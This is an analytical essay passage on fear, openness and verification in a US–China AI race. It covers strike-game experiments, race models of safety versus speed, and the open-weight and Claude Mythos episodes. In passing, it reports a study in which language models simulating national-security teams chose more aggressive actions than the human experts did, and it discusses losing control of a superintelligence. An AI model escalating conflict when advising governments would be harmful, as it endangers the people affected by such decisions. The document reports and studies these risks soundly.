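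Later findings are less clear. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, had 140 Chinese students play the game and found that 56.5 per cent attacked when both players could, and 32.4 per cent attacked when the partner had no button. The second figure is far higher than 1 in 26, perhaps partly because the instructions described the button as a way of stopping the other player from causing a loss. In this study, fear was associated with more attacks, and hope seemed to reduce them slightly. However, the researchers measured fear by asking how worried players were that the other person would press, which again mixes an emotion with a forecast.

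The findings on hope are also inconsistent. In the first of three group experiments in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), players facing a threat reported intense fear and hope but attacked no more than others. Attacks rose in the other two experiments, where the groups had leaders or could punish their members. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), a large replication project, found that hope did not affect people's judgements of risk in the way a leading theory of emotion predicts. In these games, there is fairly solid evidence that expecting to be attacked leads players to attack, but only patchy evidence that emotion does.

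This slightly supports the case for openness and cooperation, because an expectation is easier to change than a feeling. In another first-strike game, played over many rounds, Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, found that players did not attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the commitment problem from the previous section in a game where a rising player makes offers and a declining player can accept or fight. Players fought less when the shift in power was small or when the rising player could make a binding promise, as the theory predicts. They also fought less when they could talk and when they met repeatedly.

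### When groups decide

Governments are groups, and Mifune, Hizen and colleagues tested whether groups provoke more fear than individuals do. They had 399 students play alone or in teams of three, with five minutes to decide whether to attack. Lone players attacked teams no more often than they attacked each other. Teams attacked other teams at about the same rate, but they attacked lone players roughly twice as often. These results contradicted the researchers' prediction that anyone facing a team would attack more often.

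Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger side's attacks. The team had more to lose, since a lone player could cost it 1,200 yen in total, while it could cost the lone player only 400. Or the team may have attacked because it wrongly assumed that a person facing three opponents would be scared enough to strike. If the second explanation is right, a state with a lead in AI could reason the same way about a state that is behind. This is only one experiment, though, and the researchers had predicted a different result.

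Larger experiments on foreign-policy biases also give little reason to trust groups to decide better. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested whether deliberation weakens three biases that favour aggressive choices: gambling to avoid a loss, assuming that any harm was deliberate, and devaluing a proposal because the other side made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they were hierarchical or flat, and a more diverse membership did not help. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, for *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call* (2022), that groups sometimes seem to decide worse than individuals, because people may take more risks to avoid a loss when they decide together.

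### Misperception between states

Unlike students paired with strangers in an experiment, governments have a history with their rivals. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that this history affects how they interpret each other's behaviour. People fit new evidence to the beliefs they already hold. They also tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, so they can mistake confusion between two foreign ministries for a deliberate strategy.

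*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) reviews the biases that psychologists had discovered and finds that nearly all of them favour hawks, meaning people inclined to suspicion and force. Several affect whether openness can reassure a rival. People attribute an enemy's bad behaviour to its character and its good behaviour to its circumstances. If a government opened its AI laboratories to inspectors, its rivals might therefore conclude that it had done so only under pressure. Thinking harder about a rival's motives, as intelligence analysts do for a living, does not necessarily help. In one experiment, players who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives became more suspicious of them.

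People also overestimate how obvious their good intentions are, and a leader who does so will make little effort to prove them. During the Korean War, China warned that it would intervene if foreign troops crossed into North Korea. American and allied forces advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border anyway, and China sent almost 800,000 soldiers. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State at the time, wrote afterwards that the Chinese could not have had a shred of evidence that those forces threatened them.

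Attitudes to loss also affect decisions about war. Given a choice between losing $900 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the average loss is the same. Leaders of a declining state may see waiting as the certain loss and war as the gamble. If so, they could attack even when peace is slightly better by the arithmetic of the previous section.

Kahneman and Renshon's list includes the institutional habit of worst-case planning. They call it pseudo-certainty, the tendency to treat something as certain when it is certain only if some earlier event happens. Israeli hawks in the 1970s opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt because it would be valuable in a war. They were right about its value in a war, but gave too little weight to the chance that returning it would make war less likely. The same mistake could sink an AI agreement. Suppose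 that letting inspectors into data centres raises a state's chance of losing a war, if one comes, from 30 to 40 per cent, but halves the chance of war from 20 to 10 per cent. A planner whose job begins when war breaks out will consider only the first change, even though the overall risk of fighting and losing falls from 6 to 4 per cent.

Some of the biases on the list, most clearly overconfidence, have little to do with fear. In a simulated conflict, the players who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have overrated themselves. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from experiments that did not involve conflict, that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular war, and that suspicion is sometimes right. Politicians in the 1930s who explained Hitler's behaviour by Germany's circumstances would have done better to blame his character. The biases are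 a reason to expect more hostility, on average, than the facts warrant, but they cannot show whether a given rival is dangerous.

### Able Archer and Reagan's discovery

Leaders can sometimes correct for all this. In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for a leader's ability to see that the other side may be acting from fear, and that the leader's own actions may have caused that fear. This is less demanding than trust, because a president can notice that a rival is scared and still think it is hostile.

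In November 1983 NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that September, the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and the KGB was still collecting reports for Operation RYAN, a search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

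A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them no one in Washington planned to attack them. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. In his 1990 memoirs, he wrote that he had been surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans".

How frightened Soviet leaders were is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they did not expect an imminent attack. A secret review for the White House in 1990 rejected that view and concluded that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), sides with the 1984 estimate. The exercise's influence on Reagan is also hard to judge, because he had other reasons to rethink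 that autumn. But even if Soviet leaders did not panic that week, Reagan came to see that American intentions were not as obvious as he had assumed.

The exercise is awkward for advocates of openness because Soviet intelligence was watching it and could see a good deal of what NATO was doing, which was rehearsing for nuclear war.

### AI crisis games

Nobody has yet observed a real cabinet handling an AI crisis, so researchers have asked informed people to act one out, as RAND did in the exercises described earlier. Two other projects add to the evidence from those exercises.

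*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances, choosing what to develop and whom to deal with. Races between the teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players made international agreements fairly often but had trouble making them robust. The evidence is the facilitators' observations, without comparison groups, and the designers had to decide in advance how powerful and dangerous AI would become. Players who learn from the rules that racing is dangerous may well behave differently from ministers who doubt it.

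In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave teams drawn from 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models could be more aggressive than the people. This is somewhat reassuring about human experts, but it is a reason for caution if frightened governments ask AI systems for advice. However, the scenario was a military confrontation, and nobody in it was deciding whether to stop a rival from building powerful AI.

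None of these games separates fear from calculation. The RAND participants who wanted to bypass normal procedures may have been alarmed, or they may have believed that whoever came second would lose and reasoned calmly from there. Their behaviour would look the same either way, but better evidence about AGI would be much more likely to change it if they were reasoning calmly.

### How talk of a race can create fear

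Governments form their expectations of a rival partly from the stories people tell about it, and the most popular story about AI is that the United States and China are racing to develop it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI or superintelligence was weak, and that the claim could be self-fulfilling. American officials who believe it will fund a faster programme and try to hold China back. Chinese officials will then see a rival that expects to dominate them and is trying to do so, which will give them a new reason to race. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and it can escalate without either side learning anything new about the technology.

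His argument depends on what Chinese leaders wanted before talk of a race began, which outsiders can only infer from public documents and spending. Warnings about a rival can also be correct. Still, his account explains how two governments could grow more afraid of each other even if both read the evidence reasonably, because that evidence would come to include the other's reaction.

Companies can frighten a foreign government without meaning to. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, in a match the company staged as a public demonstration. The Chinese military writers mentioned earlier, whom Xiao studied in 2025, saw American state power behind AlphaGo, although DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American owner. They made the error Jervis described, in which an observer sees a central plan behind the separate actions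 of many people.

There is some experimental evidence that such stories affect behaviour. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace*, had students in the United States, China and Japan play the preemptive strike game against each other, with only a flag to identify the opponent. Chinese students attacked Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and they attacked Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese players 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese. American students treated all three nationalities alike. Groups invented for an experiment do not carry the expectations that real nationalities do. When Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi grouped students by their taste in paintings, the attack rate was 19.3 per cent whether or not the partner belonged to the same group.

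In a second study, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. Those who saw the gloomier interview attacked Chinese players 13 points more often than Japanese ones, while those who saw the more positive one showed no clear difference. The difference between the two interviews' effects fell just short of statistical significance, so the study needs repeating. The gloomier interview seems to have made people angry about China's rise, which led to more attacks, while their trust in China hardly changed. Two or three minutes of television would be little exposure compared with years of speeches about winning.

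### Whether any of this applies to governments

Experiments on students may not show how cabinets behave. Joshua Kertzer tested this concern by collecting experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, and finds that this result survived many checks. Elite samples are often small, which makes real differences easy to miss. The finding also concerns how people react to a change in the experiment, not how often a minister would choose to attack. Still, the claim that leaders are immune to these effects now needs justification.

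The better objection is that a government's routines and institutions may override a passing mood, which is why Halevy himself thinks his results apply more to everyday relationships than to governments. Almost everyone who attacked in the game did so within the first second, whereas a state that wanted to bomb a data centre would need target lists, legal advice and the cooperation of many people, some of whom might object. Kertzer and Holmes's experiments do not rule out this objection, because they tested how groups are organised and participants did not have weeks to reconsider.

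But procedures protect much better against a leader's panic than against an institution's habits, and Operation RYAN was itself a procedure. How well they work also depends on who takes part. Kertzer (2022) draws on 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 to argue that how hawkish the advisers are affects what the state does. Procedures also need time, which the RAND participants thought they lacked. Decisions would depend more on the judgement of a few people in an intelligence explosion that took weeks than in a competition that lasted ten years.

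Fear has also led states to cooperate. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev partly because he worried about nuclear war, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. In these cases the leaders had come to fear nuclear war itself, which threatened both sides and which neither could prevent alone. The idea of a US–China warning channel on AI rests on similar reasoning.

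A leader who mainly fears that a rival will get powerful AI first has a reason to hurry or to attack, while one who mainly fears that nobody will be able to control it has a reason to want both sides to slow down. The second leader may even be relieved to find that the rival is frightened too.

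## What openness reveals and when it calms a rival

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that openness reduces uncertainty and misreading, and the strike games gave it some support. But a government that opens up its AI work cannot choose what its rival concludes. The rival may learn that the work is harmless or that its own work is a year behind.

### Kinds of openness

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He asked whether each would be good for the world in the long run, and he worried mostly about AI that nobody can control. The table below uses his categories to consider how each kind of openness might affect a frightened rival. It leaves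 out data, which he thought works much like code, and adds model weights, which he did not treat separately.

| What a state reveals | What a rival learns | Effect on the gap between them | Evidence of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | How the methods work | Narrows it, if the rival has enough computing power | Little |
| Code | How to build the system | Narrows it faster | Little |
| Model weights | What one finished model can do | Lets the rival catch up to that model | Some, if the release is a real sacrifice |
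| Safety methods | How the developer keeps control of its AI | Hardly changes it | Some |
| Capabilities | How far ahead or behind it is | Exposes it | None |
| Aims | What the developer plans to do with AI | None | Direct, but easy to fake |

Bostrom most favoured openness about safety methods and aims. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else. Openness about aims should help projects whose aims appeal to many people, and a competitor that expects to gain from a rival's success has less reason to work against it. But a government planning to dominate others would publish the same aims, a weakness Fearon found in assurances generally.

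He was more worried about science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader then finds that it needs six more months to install proper controls, or that a safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a long lead it could accept the delay or the slower system, but in a close race it would lose its place to a less careful developer. Published weights help a rival more than published code does, because they give it the results of a training run it may have been unable to afford.

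When states are frightened, narrowing the gap between them shrinks the shift in power that tempts a declining state to attack. But it also makes a reckless race more likely, because no state is far enough ahead to take time for safety.

Bostrom thought openness about capabilities would help societies prepare, but would also let a government see exactly when and where to step in if it wanted to take over a leading project. He was thinking of nationalisation, but a foreign government planning sabotage could use the same information. Critics of MAIM object that rivals often cannot see each other's progress this clearly. Bostrom also mentioned, in a note, a simple model in which knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous even if that knowledge helps nobody build anything.

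### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

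A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then ask how careful the teams will be once neither can do better by changing its own safety level. For two teams, the answer depends on what they know, and no safety level can go above 1:

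- **No information.** Neither team knows even its own capability. Both choose *s* = μ ÷ 2*e*.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (1 + *e*). Strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble.
- **Public information.** Both capabilities are known. The leader chooses *s* = lead ÷ *e*, so its caution depends only on how far ahead it is.

Suppose two strong teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5, and enmity is 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If they also know each other's, the leader is ahead by 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

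To see why, suppose the leader took full precautions. The laggard would expect 0.5 from letting the leader win, but nearly 0.9 from reducing its own safety level to just under 0.9 and winning the race itself. So it would cut its precautions, and the leader would have to respond by cutting its own. Even though neither team wants the danger or misjudges the other, this would continue until the leader's safety level was 0.2 and the laggard's was 0.1. At that point, the laggard would expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from losing and no more than that from overtaking.

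In another case, two weak teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If each knows only its own capability, the winner assumes it may well be behind, chooses a safety level of one third, and causes a disaster with probability 67 per cent. If the capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is 0.4 ahead and raises its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the risk to 20 per cent. Disclosure can therefore raise or lower the risk, even in a model best known for showing that information is dangerous.

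Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When skill matters a lot, public information is worse than private information. A private race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Two teams are much more often close in skill, which is enough to make a public race dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues noted the exception shown in the last row, that public information can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

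No government could adopt a policy of ignorance, even though the no-information column seems to support one, because states know something about their own laboratories and spy on others'.

### Races that luck can decide

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a race in which luck plays a part. A parameter they call decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead is worth, and the chance of winning is

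1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. As *m* grows very large, the model turns back into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Suppose two equally capable states, with enmity of 0.5, are both taking full precautions. Each has an expected payoff of 0.75, because it has an even chance of getting 1 if it wins or 0.5 if the other does. If one state reduces its safety level by 0.1 in a race with *m* = 2, its chance of winning rises only to 55 per cent and its expected payoff falls to 0.72, so it has no reason to cut safety. With *m* = 50, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 99 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.90. The states know they are equally capable in both cases, but they will race to the bottom on safety only in the second.

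Learning each other's capabilities still calms states that are far apart and alarms states that are close, but the alarm leads to recklessness only if a small lead is nearly certain to win. In an example with strong enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information becomes riskier at about *m* = 6, where the cut of 0.1 would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent. Below that, public information is safer. The result of Armstrong and colleagues therefore holds only for very decisive races.

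Winning a technology race can become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a fairly good idea of what building a bomb would require, and they prioritized speed and secrecy. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities is most useful early and becomes dangerous near the end. A government would also have to know which stage it was in. If officials come to think that a given amount of computing power reliably produces a given improvement, they will treat the race as decisive whether or not it is.

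Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. Soviet leaders in the 1950s boasted about missiles they did not have, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and a rapid American build-up followed. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the space race was close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

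One example of each kind is too few to test the theory, and the missile race fits it less well than it seems to. By 1961 the United States had learned that it was far ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Judging by the model, it could have safely slowed down, but it went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add, in a plain-language summary of their work, that leading AI laboratories were publishing their results while still investing heavily in safety, which the older model did not predict. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

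### If the laggard can attack

Both models cover only one aggressive response, the reckless race. In both, disasters are accidents, and a state that falls behind can only cut its precautions or lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside the danger that a state might attack to prevent a shift in power.

Suppose the laggard can also attack the leader's AI programme, and expects attacking to be worth 0.3 to it. The leader is far ahead and takes full precautions. If enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 to the laggard, so it waits. If enmity is 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.1, so it attacks. In the original models, this second case is perfectly safe because a leader with a long lead has no reason to hurry.

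Enmity in these models is also a fixed number, the same for a narrow defeat as for a crushing one. But a rival slightly ahead can win contracts and prestige, while one very far ahead might be able to disarm everyone else. If the harm from losing grows with the gap, revealing a large gap could make a state that feared losing contracts and prestige fear being disarmed instead. This is the commitment problem again, and nothing the leader could reveal would reassure the laggard. A close race can also provoke an attack, because the leader is likely to be careless and the laggard would share in any resulting disaster.

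Related work suggests that enmity decides which effect is stronger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a finding from the same line of research that a larger gap increases the risk when the two sides are bitter enemies. They also cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which the time left until a weapon is finished predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. If a state were years from completion and could prove it, doing so might therefore help it avoid an attack more than publishing test scores would.

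Both race models also treat what each competitor knows as given, so no competitor can bluff, spy or choose what to publish. In practice, the governments and companies that disclose information gain something by doing so.

### What Chinese open-weight models have shown

Since DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese companies have released a series of strong models that anyone can download, while the leading American laboratories have kept theirs closed. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

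Americans learned from these releases that China, the laggard in the race models' terms, was close behind. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks DeepSeek's release revealed a smaller Chinese lag than most people abroad had believed, and that it probably surprised many officials in China too.

The release of Kimi K3 did not reassure Washington. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of "distilling" American models, or training its own system on millions of their answers. GZERO Media reports that Moonshot denied this, that several researchers doubted it was technically plausible, and that more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the government not to restrict open models. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban, but did find procurement bans, technical defences against distillation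 and support for American open models. In November, Reuters reported deep concern within the government about powerful Chinese open-weight models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

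These measures may increase tension. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that bans would invite retaliation. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, Zhang Yiyi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think the United States fears losing a technological monopoly. Still, a disclosure rule for Airbnb is far less aggressive than sabotage. It is also hard to blame the openness itself, because an equally good and cheap closed Chinese model would have worried American companies and officials too, and they would have known less about it.

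Open weights let a foreign government run its own tests without asking permission. Webster reports that American and British government testers examined recent Chinese models and rated them as significantly behind in offensive cyber ability. Such testing is better evidence than a company's own claims, and this finding should calm an American official. But the official also knows that anyone else can download the model, remove its safeguards and use it for attacks.

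A released model also shows only the minimum its country is capable of. It cannot prove that no stronger model exists in a closed laboratory, and in Debs and Monteiro's account, peace depends on that kind of proof. A rival would need something closer to inspection to find out.

### Whether releasing a model is a sign of good intentions

Giving away a valuable technology could be a costly signal, an act requiring a sacrifice that a state with hostile plans would be unwilling to make. But Webster lists several ways in which releasing models benefits China: foreign users build on Chinese technology, start-ups attract investment and talent, and American companies find it harder to charge high prices. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, proposes five explanations, several of which it says may be true at once. The first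 is that the models cost far less to train than American ones. A government that wanted to dominate AI could release the same models for the same reasons.

American readers have drawn that conclusion. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises Congress, presents China's open releases as a way to reinforce its industrial dominance, since wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) offers a more defensive reading, in which openness is a way for China to depend less on foreign technology. It finds that around the shocks it studied, developers' copying of code from Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. If that reading is right, American restrictions encouraged some of the openness that now alarms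 Washington.

Publishing its best model would be stronger evidence of a state's peaceful intentions if that state were the leader, because it would give up part of its advantage, whereas a laggard gives its main rival nothing the rival lacks. The leader would also lose the option of pausing for safety, which Bostrom wanted a leader to have, so even a well-intentioned leader has reason to refuse.

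A country that releases its AI models openly can stop doing so, though it cannot take back the models already released. Bostrom noted that openness that can be reversed is not a credible promise to share advanced AI later. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, cooperation and sharing. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from the same month, China's commerce ministry had just been discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Webster sees an unresolved tension between openness and control in Xi's speech, and Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, finds no guarantee that state support for open weights will continue.

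The two governments' policies are less opposed than the companies' behaviour suggests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models while calling for stronger controls on computing power. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) expects that the United States may encourage openness up to some capability level and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. Chinese legal experts proposed a similar approach at a meeting in May 2026, suggesting that the most sensitive models be kept from public release or restricted to domestic use. If both countries do this, each will see much of the other's ordinary AI but very little of the advanced AI it fears most.

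### Claude Mythos and the effect of announcing a capability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and gave access to a small group of partners. The American government then took more control over access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, reports that the administration had begun to choose which companies and organisations could use the newest models, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This openness covered capabilities and little else, so China's government heard a lot about what Mythos could do but could not test it or use it for defence.

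It did not reassure Beijing. Two sources cited by The Straits Times said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed to develop its own Mythos. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this private fear with China's public support for open AI.

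The fear became public in September, when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The models' abilities were enough to prompt his warning, as one would expect from security officials who plan around what a rival can do.

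Saying nothing about Mythos might not have been better. Chinese intelligence could have discovered it anyway, and a secret American hacking model would have looked more like a weapon than one its maker had announced. The kind of openness Bostrom liked best might have helped. When defenders use such a model to repair widely used software, the repairs can protect Chinese users as well as American ones. Sharing them promptly would give China less to fear from Mythos without giving it the model.

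Close competition also did not make Washington abandon precautions, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict in a decisive race. Washington tightened access to models in the same month Kimi K3 appeared. But limiting who may use a model does not necessarily slow work on the next one, and outsiders cannot easily see how carefully that work is done.

### Being open about hostile aims

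Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026, days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and that he pressed for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering. Amodei does not speak for the American government, but Chinese military writers saw state power behind AlphaGo, which suggests that some Chinese readers will not distinguish his views from the government's.

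The next day a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a blog post that went viral in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that if he slacked off or obstructed training, other companies' models would develop anyway, so he had "no choice" but to join the arms race. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and concluded that it should be open and cheap for everyone. He is one engineer, and his reasoning may differ from that of the officials who decide what DeepSeek can release. But he understood Amodei correctly, since Amodei had said plainly that he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Bostrom expected openness about aims to build trust when a wide range of people could support those aims, and few people in China could support keeping the United States ahead.

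## Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

A government does not have to race if it would rather hold back when its rival does, and can find out that the rival is holding back. This is true even if it feels, like Liu Shengyu, that it has to race because others will.

### When holding back pays

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like Rousseau's stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

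| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which must be a mistake. With the printed values, a state would do best to hold back whether or not its rival raced, so there would be no dilemma, but they write that a state should race if its rival races.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a state could be fairly suspicious of its rival and still hold back. But if racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 8*p*, and the threshold rises to 1/2. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

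Katzke and Futerman say that the threshold falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. That gap is 9 in both of these examples, so it cannot be the only factor. The threshold also depends on the temptation to race alone and, as Jervis stressed, on the harm of being left behind. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, the original threshold of 11 per cent rises to 58 per cent.

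Most of the disagreement is about how much winning would be worth. Katzke and Futerman think it would be worth little because the winner would have to survive three dangers: an attack by a rival before the system was finished, loss of control over the system, and a seizure of power at home by the few people who controlled it. They derive these dangers from the racers' own assumptions. If a superintelligence could defeat every army, it could also destroy the state that built it. It would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the catastrophes a race might cause rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others.

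Someone who expects to keep control of the AI system, and expects rivals to give way without a fight, will rank racing alone much higher. Others doubt that AI will bring a decisive advantage and mainly expect growth and better medicine. They may prefer a joint race to joint restraint, which would leave no basis for an agreement.

An example elsewhere in Katzke and Futerman's paper shows that a state that thinks it is about to win needs far more assurance than 11 per cent. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it believed China was at least 90 per cent likely to hold back.

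Monitoring can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided cheating is detected early enough for the other state to restart its own programme. Suppose each state gets 10 if both comply and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 12. A state that cheats then gets 12 if it is not caught and 1 if it is, because the other state races too. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth 12 − 11*d* on average, which is less than the 10 from complying once *d* is above 18 per cent. If racing alone is worth 100, *d* has to be above 91 per cent. An agreement is therefore still possible when the gain from racing alone is large, but it requires much better monitoring.

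Katzke and Futerman also hope that states could trust each other partly because each knows the other is rational. The preemptive strike game is a reason for caution, because it was also a trust dilemma and nearly half the players attacked.

### Why states refuse inspectors

If monitoring can make cheating unprofitable, arms control agreements should be more common than they are. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes their rarity to the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections that reveal enough to confirm compliance may also show a rival how to attack. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

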